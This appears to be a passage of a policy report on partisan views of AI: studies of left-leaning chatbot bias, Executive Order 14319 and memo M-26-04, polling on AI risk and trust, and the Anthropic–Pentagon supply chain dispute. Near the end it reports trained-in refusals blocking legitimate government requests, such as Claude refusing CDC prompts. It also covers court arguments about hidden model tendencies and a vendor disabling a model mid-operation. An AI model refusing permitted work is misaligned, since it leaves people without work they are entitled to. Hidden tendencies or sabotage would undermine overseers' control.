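Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how well ten models predict political texts in 37 languages. The models predicted the words of social democrats better than those of nationalists and the far right, and post-training hardly changed the pattern. But they also predicted mainstream conservative parties well, and predicted the far left less well than the social democrats. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on whether a party is established than on whether it is left-wing. How well a model predicts a text also doesn't show whether its answers would agree with that text.

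Post-training probably adds to the lean in some models. OLMo's post-training text contained less politics than the text used earlier in its training, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one in one dataset and six to one in another. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models moved left when developers fine-tuned them. But Tam found that Llama became more neutral. Before post-training, it completed one sentence by calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and another by calling Medicare for All a disaster. Afterward it described both issues neutrally. Post-training can therefore add a slant or suppress one, depending on what the developer rewards.

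Developers can also pass on an outlook during post-training, whether or not they intend to. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of open models before and after post-training, and in six of them post-training moved the answers toward the view of the developer's country or region. The paper covers attitudes to countries rather than left-right politics, but its finding supports a modest form of the developer-ideology frame.

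Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can also make the model withhold things it knows. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that it made many models refuse sensitive questions about culture without making them less accurate on the questions they did answer. This is close to what critics of AI censorship suspect, but the study did not measure whether the refusals favored the left.

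The LessWrong post suggests how chatbots might come to lean left. Much of the openly bigoted text on the internet appears alongside praise for Trump, so training a model to avoid bigotry could also make it more likely to avoid ordinary conservative opinions. Companies also have a stronger incentive to prevent bigoted output than to prevent overcorrection, since Grok's praise of Hitler hurt xAI's business more than Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis hurt Google's. The idea is plausible, but the post offers no experiment to support it.

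A fair test would train two copies of one base model, one with refusal examples and one without, and keep everything else the same. None of these studies did that. Developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it is hard to tell which of them shifted a model's politics. The evidence supports blaming the training text and, in some models, post-training as a whole, but not safety training in particular, and still less the refusals that concern weapons.

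### Whether harmless and honest models must lean left

Some defenders of safety training agree with conservatives that chatbots lean left but see nothing wrong with the lean. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias".

Hagendorff says that making a model harmless means, in practice, training it to avoid hate speech, harassment and discrimination. These aims reflect concern for harm and fairness, the values liberals stress most. Conservatives put more weight than liberals do on loyalty, authority and the sacred, and no major lab tells its models to honor those. Honesty means following the best evidence, which puts a model at odds with people who deny climate change or the benefits of vaccines, who Hagendorff notes are more common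 on the far right. On this argument, the lean results from training a model well, and removing it would make the model more harmful or less truthful.

The part about honesty has some experimental support. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which grade another model's outputs during training, to prefer true statements to false ones, using facts that were almost entirely nonpolitical. They then had the reward models grade 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one from the left and one from the right. In 11 of 12 setups, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The result is awkward for Musk, who expects a truth-seeking AI to be free of "woke" politics. But the lean was strongest on climate, energy and labor unions, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Scientific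 consensus might explain the result on climate but not the one on unions, and the researchers left the cause open.

The part about harm is weaker, because people on both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about who suffers it. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a child, and supporters of long prison sentences often want to protect future victims. A developer can teach a model not to help anyone hurt other people without settling either dispute. Hagendorff also cites studies that link left-wing views to open-mindedness and left-wing governments to better public health. Even if those correlations hold, they do not explain why a model that refuses to describe a nerve agent would favor higher taxes.

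Gemini is the best evidence that training a model to be harmless does not necessarily make it lean left. Google trains Gemini to be harmless, yet readers in 2025 found Google's models close to neutral, and a year later Gemini gave both sides of nearly every question. Hagendorff answers that neutrality can amount to indifference to harm. It sometimes does. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini would not say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more damage to society. But a model can condemn Hitler and still give both sides of the death penalty debate.

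If Hagendorff were right, conservatives would have a good reason to oppose safety training, since it would make the software they use biased against their politics. On present evidence the argument is mostly wrong, which advocates of safety measures should welcome.

### Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. As an example, it cites Gemini's false pictures of historical figures, without naming Gemini. It also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" the AI that companies sell to private customers. The order therefore covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles for them.

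- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

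The neutrality principle is looser than the order's title suggests. A lean that a model picked up from its training text is not intentional, and a company can comply by disclosing its ideological judgments instead of removing them. But the principle also plainly requires that models "be neutral", so a hostile official could apply it to a lean that nobody intended.

On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's words "such as DEI". Agencies must write both principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules and give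 employees a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

Every vendor has to supply four things: an acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot that will serve the public, can also ask for:

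- steps in training that affect accuracy, and the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond;
- the types of output that moderation and safety filters block;
- results of the company's own tests for bias, and how it ran them;
- any training done abroad, any changes made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the federal one, such as a foreign country or an American state, and, if the vendor did not develop the model, any changes it made itself.

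Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable", but they are not banned from doing so. The order also directs the budget office to let companies comply in different ways.

National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The requirements also do not cover models that agencies obtain under free open-source licenses, or AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. Agencies are to treat the terms as a condition of payment, and can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract after a reasonable time to fix the problem also pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

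Neither document forbids a company to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that trains its model not to explain nerve agents only has to disclose, if an agency asks, that its filters block such answers. The greater risk to safety measures is that the documents specify no standard test, acceptable level of slant or list of dogmas, so whichever officials are in office decide what neutrality means. A Democratic administration could use the same words against a model it considered right-wing.

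### How agencies have applied the rule

In a May acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include the principles in new solicitations and orders. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, has tried to go further. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have subjected contractors to unannounced government assessments for bias and ideological neutrality, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA contractors*. The draft would also have required AI providers to accept use of their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", one of the conditions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes.

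A revised draft dropped the wording about lawful purposes but kept the neutrality provision. A coalition led by the privacy group EPIC asked the agency to remove the provision too, calling it technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

The tests of GPT-5.5 show that the second and third objections are serious. An official could fail the model by copying The Washington Post's instructions and reporting that 80 percent of its answers were one-sided, or pass it by removing those instructions and the fringe questions and reporting 16 percent. A published test with fixed questions would prevent this, and companies would know what they were expected to achieve.

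### The developers' own tests

Agencies can ask vendors for results from the vendors' own bias tests, so these tests may become the main evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in the autumn of 2025.

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged, and scored its models' answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting only one side and stating political opinions as the model's own. It reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how biased the answers are when users ask about politics.

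Anthropic tested several chatbots with 1,350 pairs of prompts that requested the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, and checked whether each model treated both equally well. Two Claude models were even-handed in 94 and 95 percent of pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Two competitors scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Anthropic did not publish the results only to flatter itself.

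Hall considers both efforts serious but objects that the companies used their own models as judges. A slanted model may not detect the same slant in an answer, and Hall's research with Westwood and Grimmer found that AI graders often differ from ordinary Americans in which answers they rate as slanted. The public is also unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models.

Grok's results suggest a further limit. It did very well on Anthropic's test in the same year that American readers judged it the most left-leaning model. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good speeches for a Republican and a Democrat and still give the Democrat's answer when someone asks only what the country should do.

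## What right-leaning voters say about AI companies and AI risk

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans chatbots' answers to political questions, Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did. Yet in surveys from 2026, Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do and worry less about AI. Most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and most want stricter regulation.

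People who had adopted the developer-ideology frame would probably have answered differently. Some Republican voters surely hold it, but pollsters have seldom asked about it directly, so nobody knows how many do. Pollsters have mostly asked how worried people are and how much confidence they have in companies and in government, and a person's answers to these questions need not match. Someone may think that ChatGPT leans left and still trust OpenAI to stop it from helping a terrorist, or trust OpenAI but not Congress.

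### Worry about AI

In Pew Research Center surveys before 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. In 2025, about half of each party said so.

By September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Democrats were clearly more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey for The Economist on September 18–21. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over the six days to October 5, according to 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026), a report from Taiwan. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, but it deserves less weight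 because it is a single sheet of results that names no pollster.

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 蕃新聞 | 80% | 61% |
| Government should limit data center construction | 蕃新聞 | 69% | 43% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |

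The parties differ most on data centers and on how serious the risks are. YouGov's figures include only people who gave the most alarmed answer, so they are a better guide to how strongly people feel than to how many are worried. When people have to choose between safety and innovation, the gap between the parties shrinks to 7 points, and only 18 percent of Republicans choose innovation.

Republicans and Democrats also agree on the danger that safety researchers put first, which is losing control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. This is easy to agree with because hardly anyone wants AI out of control and the question mentioned no trade-offs. Respondents disagreed more about other goals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too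 fast* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment.

Fear that AI could threaten humanity extends well beyond Democrats. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73 percent. Neither figure is broken down by party, but Democrats and people who lean Democratic make up only about half of the public.

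Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university. Like distrust of developers' ideology, this is a fear of human intentions, but it concerns people who misuse AI rather than the companies that build it.

Sacks had told conservatives to fear Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, but did not report his party. He worried mainly about losing his job to a self-driving truck. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that "people relate to that".

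Very few Americans share the tech right's wish for AI to advance faster. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted February 17–23, in which only 2 percent said AI was advancing too slowly. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would make up only about one in twenty Republicans. Another 19 percent of all adults thought the pace was about right.

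### Confidence in AI companies

Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly and, separately, in the government to regulate it effectively. The table gives the percentages who answered "not too much" or "none", as reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

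| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

The share of all adults with little or no confidence in the companies stayed at 59 percent. Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so, but most Republicans still had little or no confidence. The question also covers both the companies that build AI and every business that uses it, such as a bank with a chatbot, so it only loosely measures what people think of developers.

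The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies each year, including individual AI developers. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Asked about AI in general, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, said that "for a decade we've seen Big Tech more left, more progressive," but he thought the AI companies other than Anthropic had now shifted to the right.

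Conservative commentators attack Anthropic more than any other AI company, yet its party gap was just 1 point (Axios does not say in which direction). Anthropic ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. With so small a gap, Republicans must have rated Anthropic about as well as everyone else did. The attacks may still have done some damage, because Anthropic lacked the advantage among Republicans that OpenAI had. But it may equally have lacked that advantage because Democrats liked it better than its rivals after its clash with the Trump administration.

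In a February survey, 6 percent of adults said they used Anthropic's Claude and 44 percent said they used ChatGPT (Pew Research Center 2026), so opinions of Anthropic probably owe more to the news than to using Claude. Harris's scores combine views of a company's ethics with views of its products and prospects, so a person can rate OpenAI well for its growth without trusting its motives.

Axios offers two explanations for the change since 2024. Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured his supporters, and young people, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. Harris found that 42 percent of Generation Z expected AI to harm their pay and job opportunities, compared with 33 percent of millennials. The timing fits the first explanation better, because young people already leaned Democratic in 2024, when Democrats and Republicans rated OpenAI almost equally. However, young people's fears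 about jobs may have grown since then.

These results suggest that Republican voters had not adopted their leaders' suspicion of AI developers. Between 2024 and 2026, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", Jordan wrote to 16 companies about censorship, and Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Republican confidence in the companies rose nonetheless, although these actions may have kept it from rising further.

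Republicans' higher trust in AI companies does not mean they approve of how the companies handle danger. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covers a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. A figure that high must include many Republicans.

### Confidence in government

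Opinions of the government changed more than opinions of the companies. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it, mostly because their own doubts had grown.

Republicans became more confident in the government over the same 18 months that Democrats became much less confident. A change in the government's technical skill is unlikely to explain both shifts, so both groups were probably judging who would be in charge. If so, a Democratic president would make Republicans less confident again, and a regulator that Republicans accept today could look partisan to them after the next election.

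Voters can doubt that the government will regulate well and still want it to act. Among Republicans, 61 percent had little or no confidence in the government as a regulator in February, and 61 percent wanted stricter regulation in October. If the same people had answered both polls, at least a fifth of the Republicans would have held both opinions. Someone may want strict rules but expect Washington to write weak ones.

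Majorities in both parties supported stricter regulation, although the Reuters/Ipsos poll found a sizable 19-point gap between them. Annenberg researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found a smaller gap. Part of the difference may come from the word "stricter", which prompts people to compare the rules they want with those already in place. Republicans who approve of the current administration have a reason to be satisfied with its rules.

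In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Among all registered voters, 57 percent said this of the administration and 54 percent said it of Congress.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage, although the pollster's figures tend to favor Republicans. An AP-NORC poll that let people reject both parties may explain the contradiction. Of the adults interviewed, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. If a poll makes that last group choose a party, the result will depend heavily on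 the question's wording.

### Belief that AI is politically biased

Few surveys appear to ask directly about AI developers' politics or motives. Pew Research Center's published questions from February cover privacy, companionship and smart doorbells, but not developers' political views or partisan bias in chatbots, although Pew withheld some questions. When Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots led with 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction with 8 percent. Technology companies drew 1 percent, and political bias was not among the categories Pew listed. This is only weak evidence that developers' politics or bias are not what people think of first, because Pew asked for a type of AI, not a complaint.

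Voters may have opinions about AI companies' intentions even though nobody has asked for them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked people to judge only chatbots' answers, not the companies' intentions. When Pew asked in 2020, Republicans overwhelmingly suspected social media sites of deliberate censorship, and a similar question about chatbots might well get a similar answer.

The evidence suggests that many Republicans could believe chatbots lean left without seeing this as the main danger of AI, or even as a reason to distrust the companies. People tolerate faults in products they find useful. They may also attribute the slant to the internet text chatbots are trained on, which would be at least partly correct.

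Most Republican voters also do not seem to share Andreessen's view that "safety" is a cover for political control, since 73 percent of them chose "safety" over "innovation" in *Trump and AI*. But the question did not define the word, and respondents may have been thinking of children, jobs or hackers. Someone who chose "safety" could still object to a company's "safety team" after reading that it had trained a chatbot to avoid an argument about immigration.

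A useful survey would cover the dangers separately. Pollsters could ask voters whether it is worse for developers to build their own politics into AI or to lose control of it, then ask the same voters which companies they trust and whether they want binding rules. Without such a survey, claims that conservative voters see AI as a left-wing project rest mainly on what conservative leaders say.

### "Safety" and "bias reduction"

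Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, predicted that Republicans would accept measures against dangerous chatbot content but resist measures against bias. They should do so if they object only to imposed politics, whereas they should dislike both kinds of measure if they regard all restrictions on chatbots as censorship. The researchers surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, shortly after the controversy over Google Gemini's pictures of historical figures.

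Participants rated how important several features were in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). "Safety" meant measures to stop the AI from producing or promoting illegal, dangerous or harmful content. "Bias mitigation" meant finding and reducing biases in its output, "ensuring fairness and equity" across groups of people. Participants also rated the importance of accuracy and of encouraging positive social values by showing "an aspirational view of society".

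Americans rated safety (5.65) and bias reduction (5.54) almost equally, while Germans rated safety more clearly above bias reduction (5.29 to 4.75). Promoting an aspirational view of society came last in both countries, at about 4.5, which suggests that people are warier of a company trying to improve society through its chatbot than of one trying to make the chatbot fair.

The study does not report results for Republicans, because it compares Democratic supporters with everyone else, including independents who lean toward neither party. Democrats valued all four features more, including accuracy, which is not a particularly progressive cause, so the lower ratings from other Americans need not mean that they saw safety as censorship. The party difference over bias reduction was also larger in Germany, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared Green Party supporters with all other Germans.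 The two comparisons are not quite alike, since Greens made up 15 percent of the German sample and Democrats 47 percent of the American one, but a specifically American backlash against "woke AI" should have made the difference larger in the United States.

Conservatives and people on the right rated accuracy, safety and bias reduction as less important than liberals and people on the left did. But strong supporters of free speech rated all three as more important than other people did. This conflicts with research on social media, which has found that people who care most about free speech often resist content moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think a chatbot's output deserves the same protection as a person's speech. The free speech pattern was weaker in the United States than in Germany, so it is only modest evidence against the idea that Americans who value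 free speech see AI safety as an attack on it.

About a quarter of the American participants were Republicans, so a new analysis of the same data could compare how they rated safety and bias reduction. It would not show what they meant by "bias", however. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT leans left might strongly support reducing bias but mean something quite different by it than the researchers did.

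### Seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw pairs of imaginary regulations and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The experiment combined these features at random to measure how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

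Participants chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This preference was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. Americans also preferred to have governments rather than technology firms write the rules, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation.

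A person's position on the left or right did not affect these choices, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favor government regulation more. Neither ideology nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation at all. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly. This evidence suggests that what people think AI will do matters more than their general politics, and that distrust of the companies does not drive the demand for rules.

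The finding about ideology applies less directly to American Republicans. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A religious conservative who favors generous pensions could count as left-wing on that scale. They also combined seven countries, so a partisan divide in one could disappear in the average. And because every option was a regulation, participants who wanted none could not show that in their choices. The experiment shows that a left–right split over AI regulation is not inevitable, but one could still develop in a country whose parties try to create it.

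### Populists within the party

Party identity is a poor measure of populism, the belief that a self-serving elite governs against the interests of ordinary people. Hawley and Sacks are both Republicans, but their supporters could want quite different things. None of the published figures by party from autumn 2026 separates populist Republicans from the rest. Doing so would require asking people how far they agree with statements about elites and ordinary citizens.

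Lundgren and Tallberg come closest by comparing elites with everyone else. They counted people as elite if they had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Non-elites favored safety over innovation more strongly than elites did, as Bannon might expect, but had a weaker preference for government over technology firms. Social position is not the same as populism, though. Bannon, for example, would probably have counted as elite because he is a former Goldman Sachs banker.

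The populists' economic complaint has very wide support. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, as International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) also reports. Only 60 percent said the same of illegal immigration, the issue on which Trump built his movement. Agreement about AI was so broad that it almost certainly included a majority of Republicans. People can share this worry without caring what developers believe, because a trucker replaced by a machine loses the same wages whatever the politics of the people who built it.

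In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of how he was handling AI. Another 18 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI, and some of them may be populists who think he is too close to the industry. The largest group, 42 percent, was unsure. These voters had a firm opinion of Trump but not of his AI policy, so they may be the easiest for him to persuade.

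## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the power of party cues

In political science, a "party cue" is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about which side of an issue is theirs. Cues should matter most when people are undecided, as many Republicans were about AI. On February 27, 2026, Trump gave them a very clear cue when he called Anthropic "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. One pollster had asked Americans about the company's dispute with the Pentagon two days before his announcement, and another began asking nine days after it. The episode is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether Republican voters follow when the president adopts the developer-ideology frame.

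### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts, which neither side disputes, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

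Military users had a looser usage policy than the public. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even to carry out offensive cyber operations, but the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

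In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained both in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

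The first reason is close to what safety researchers call a control problem, because the builder did not trust the system to do as it was told. The second is a judgment about liberty, and Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But those values are not obviously left-wing. Anyone who shares Sacks's fear of an Orwellian AI has a reason to welcome a ban on using AI to watch Americans.

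### The ultimatum and the president's post

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

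Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that "Leftwing nut jobs" were trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense.

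These posts turned a disagreement about two contract terms into one about what Anthropic's founders believe. At the meeting three days earlier, Hegseth had not called Claude unsafe or insecure.

The formal designation came on March 3, under two laws. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. To justify the designation, the Pentagon produced a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

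### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each law. The case under the newer law, from 2018, went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers that case. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, took the other case.

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the older law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and it could still switch to another company by any lawful means (CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). Two weeks later, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain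 Risk" Designation* (2026)). The country was at war with Iran, and the judges were reluctant to spare one company financial harm by managing how the military obtained AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)).

The government's argument changed as the cases went on. Michael's memo had stressed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. At a hearing on July 30, described by Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, turned to what might happen before delivery. He said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check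 that it meets specifications but cannot inspect an AI model that way. Anthropic, he argued, could build a new "corporate moral judgment" into the next version without telling anyone.

Harlow had a point about the technology, since nobody can reliably read a model's hidden tendencies from its billions of numbers. This is one reason safety researchers worry about control. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the same is true of every advanced model. Musk, for instance, had changed one of Grok's answers overnight. Mongan added that a saboteur would be unlikely to take a public stand over contract terms and would instead promise anything, then carry out the sabotage. The government needed a reason to think Anthropic deceitful in order to single it out, but the company had openly declared the limits in question.

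Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misused the 2010 law. She wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic". Later discussions supported her conclusion, as several agencies spent the spring considering how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model. She ruled for the government on a few points, including a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor.

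The Pentagon did not treat Lin's decision as removing the label. Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was partly right, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking that Claude posed a risk the law covers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. Katsas also referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important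 operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

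The two courts applied different laws and also focused on different kinds of safety measure. Lin dealt mainly with the usage policy, which cannot make Claude stop working. The appeals court also relied on refusals trained into the model, noting that these had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one built for government. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that refusals designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that the military's own version would fail in battle.

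Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect when the appeals panel decided the case, blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.

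### The Pentagon's best argument

The Pentagon has a serious case that does not depend on calling anyone woke. Americans elect the people who decide when and how the country uses force, and can vote them out, but they did not elect Amodei. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has taken over a public decision. Thayer (2026) puts this well on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

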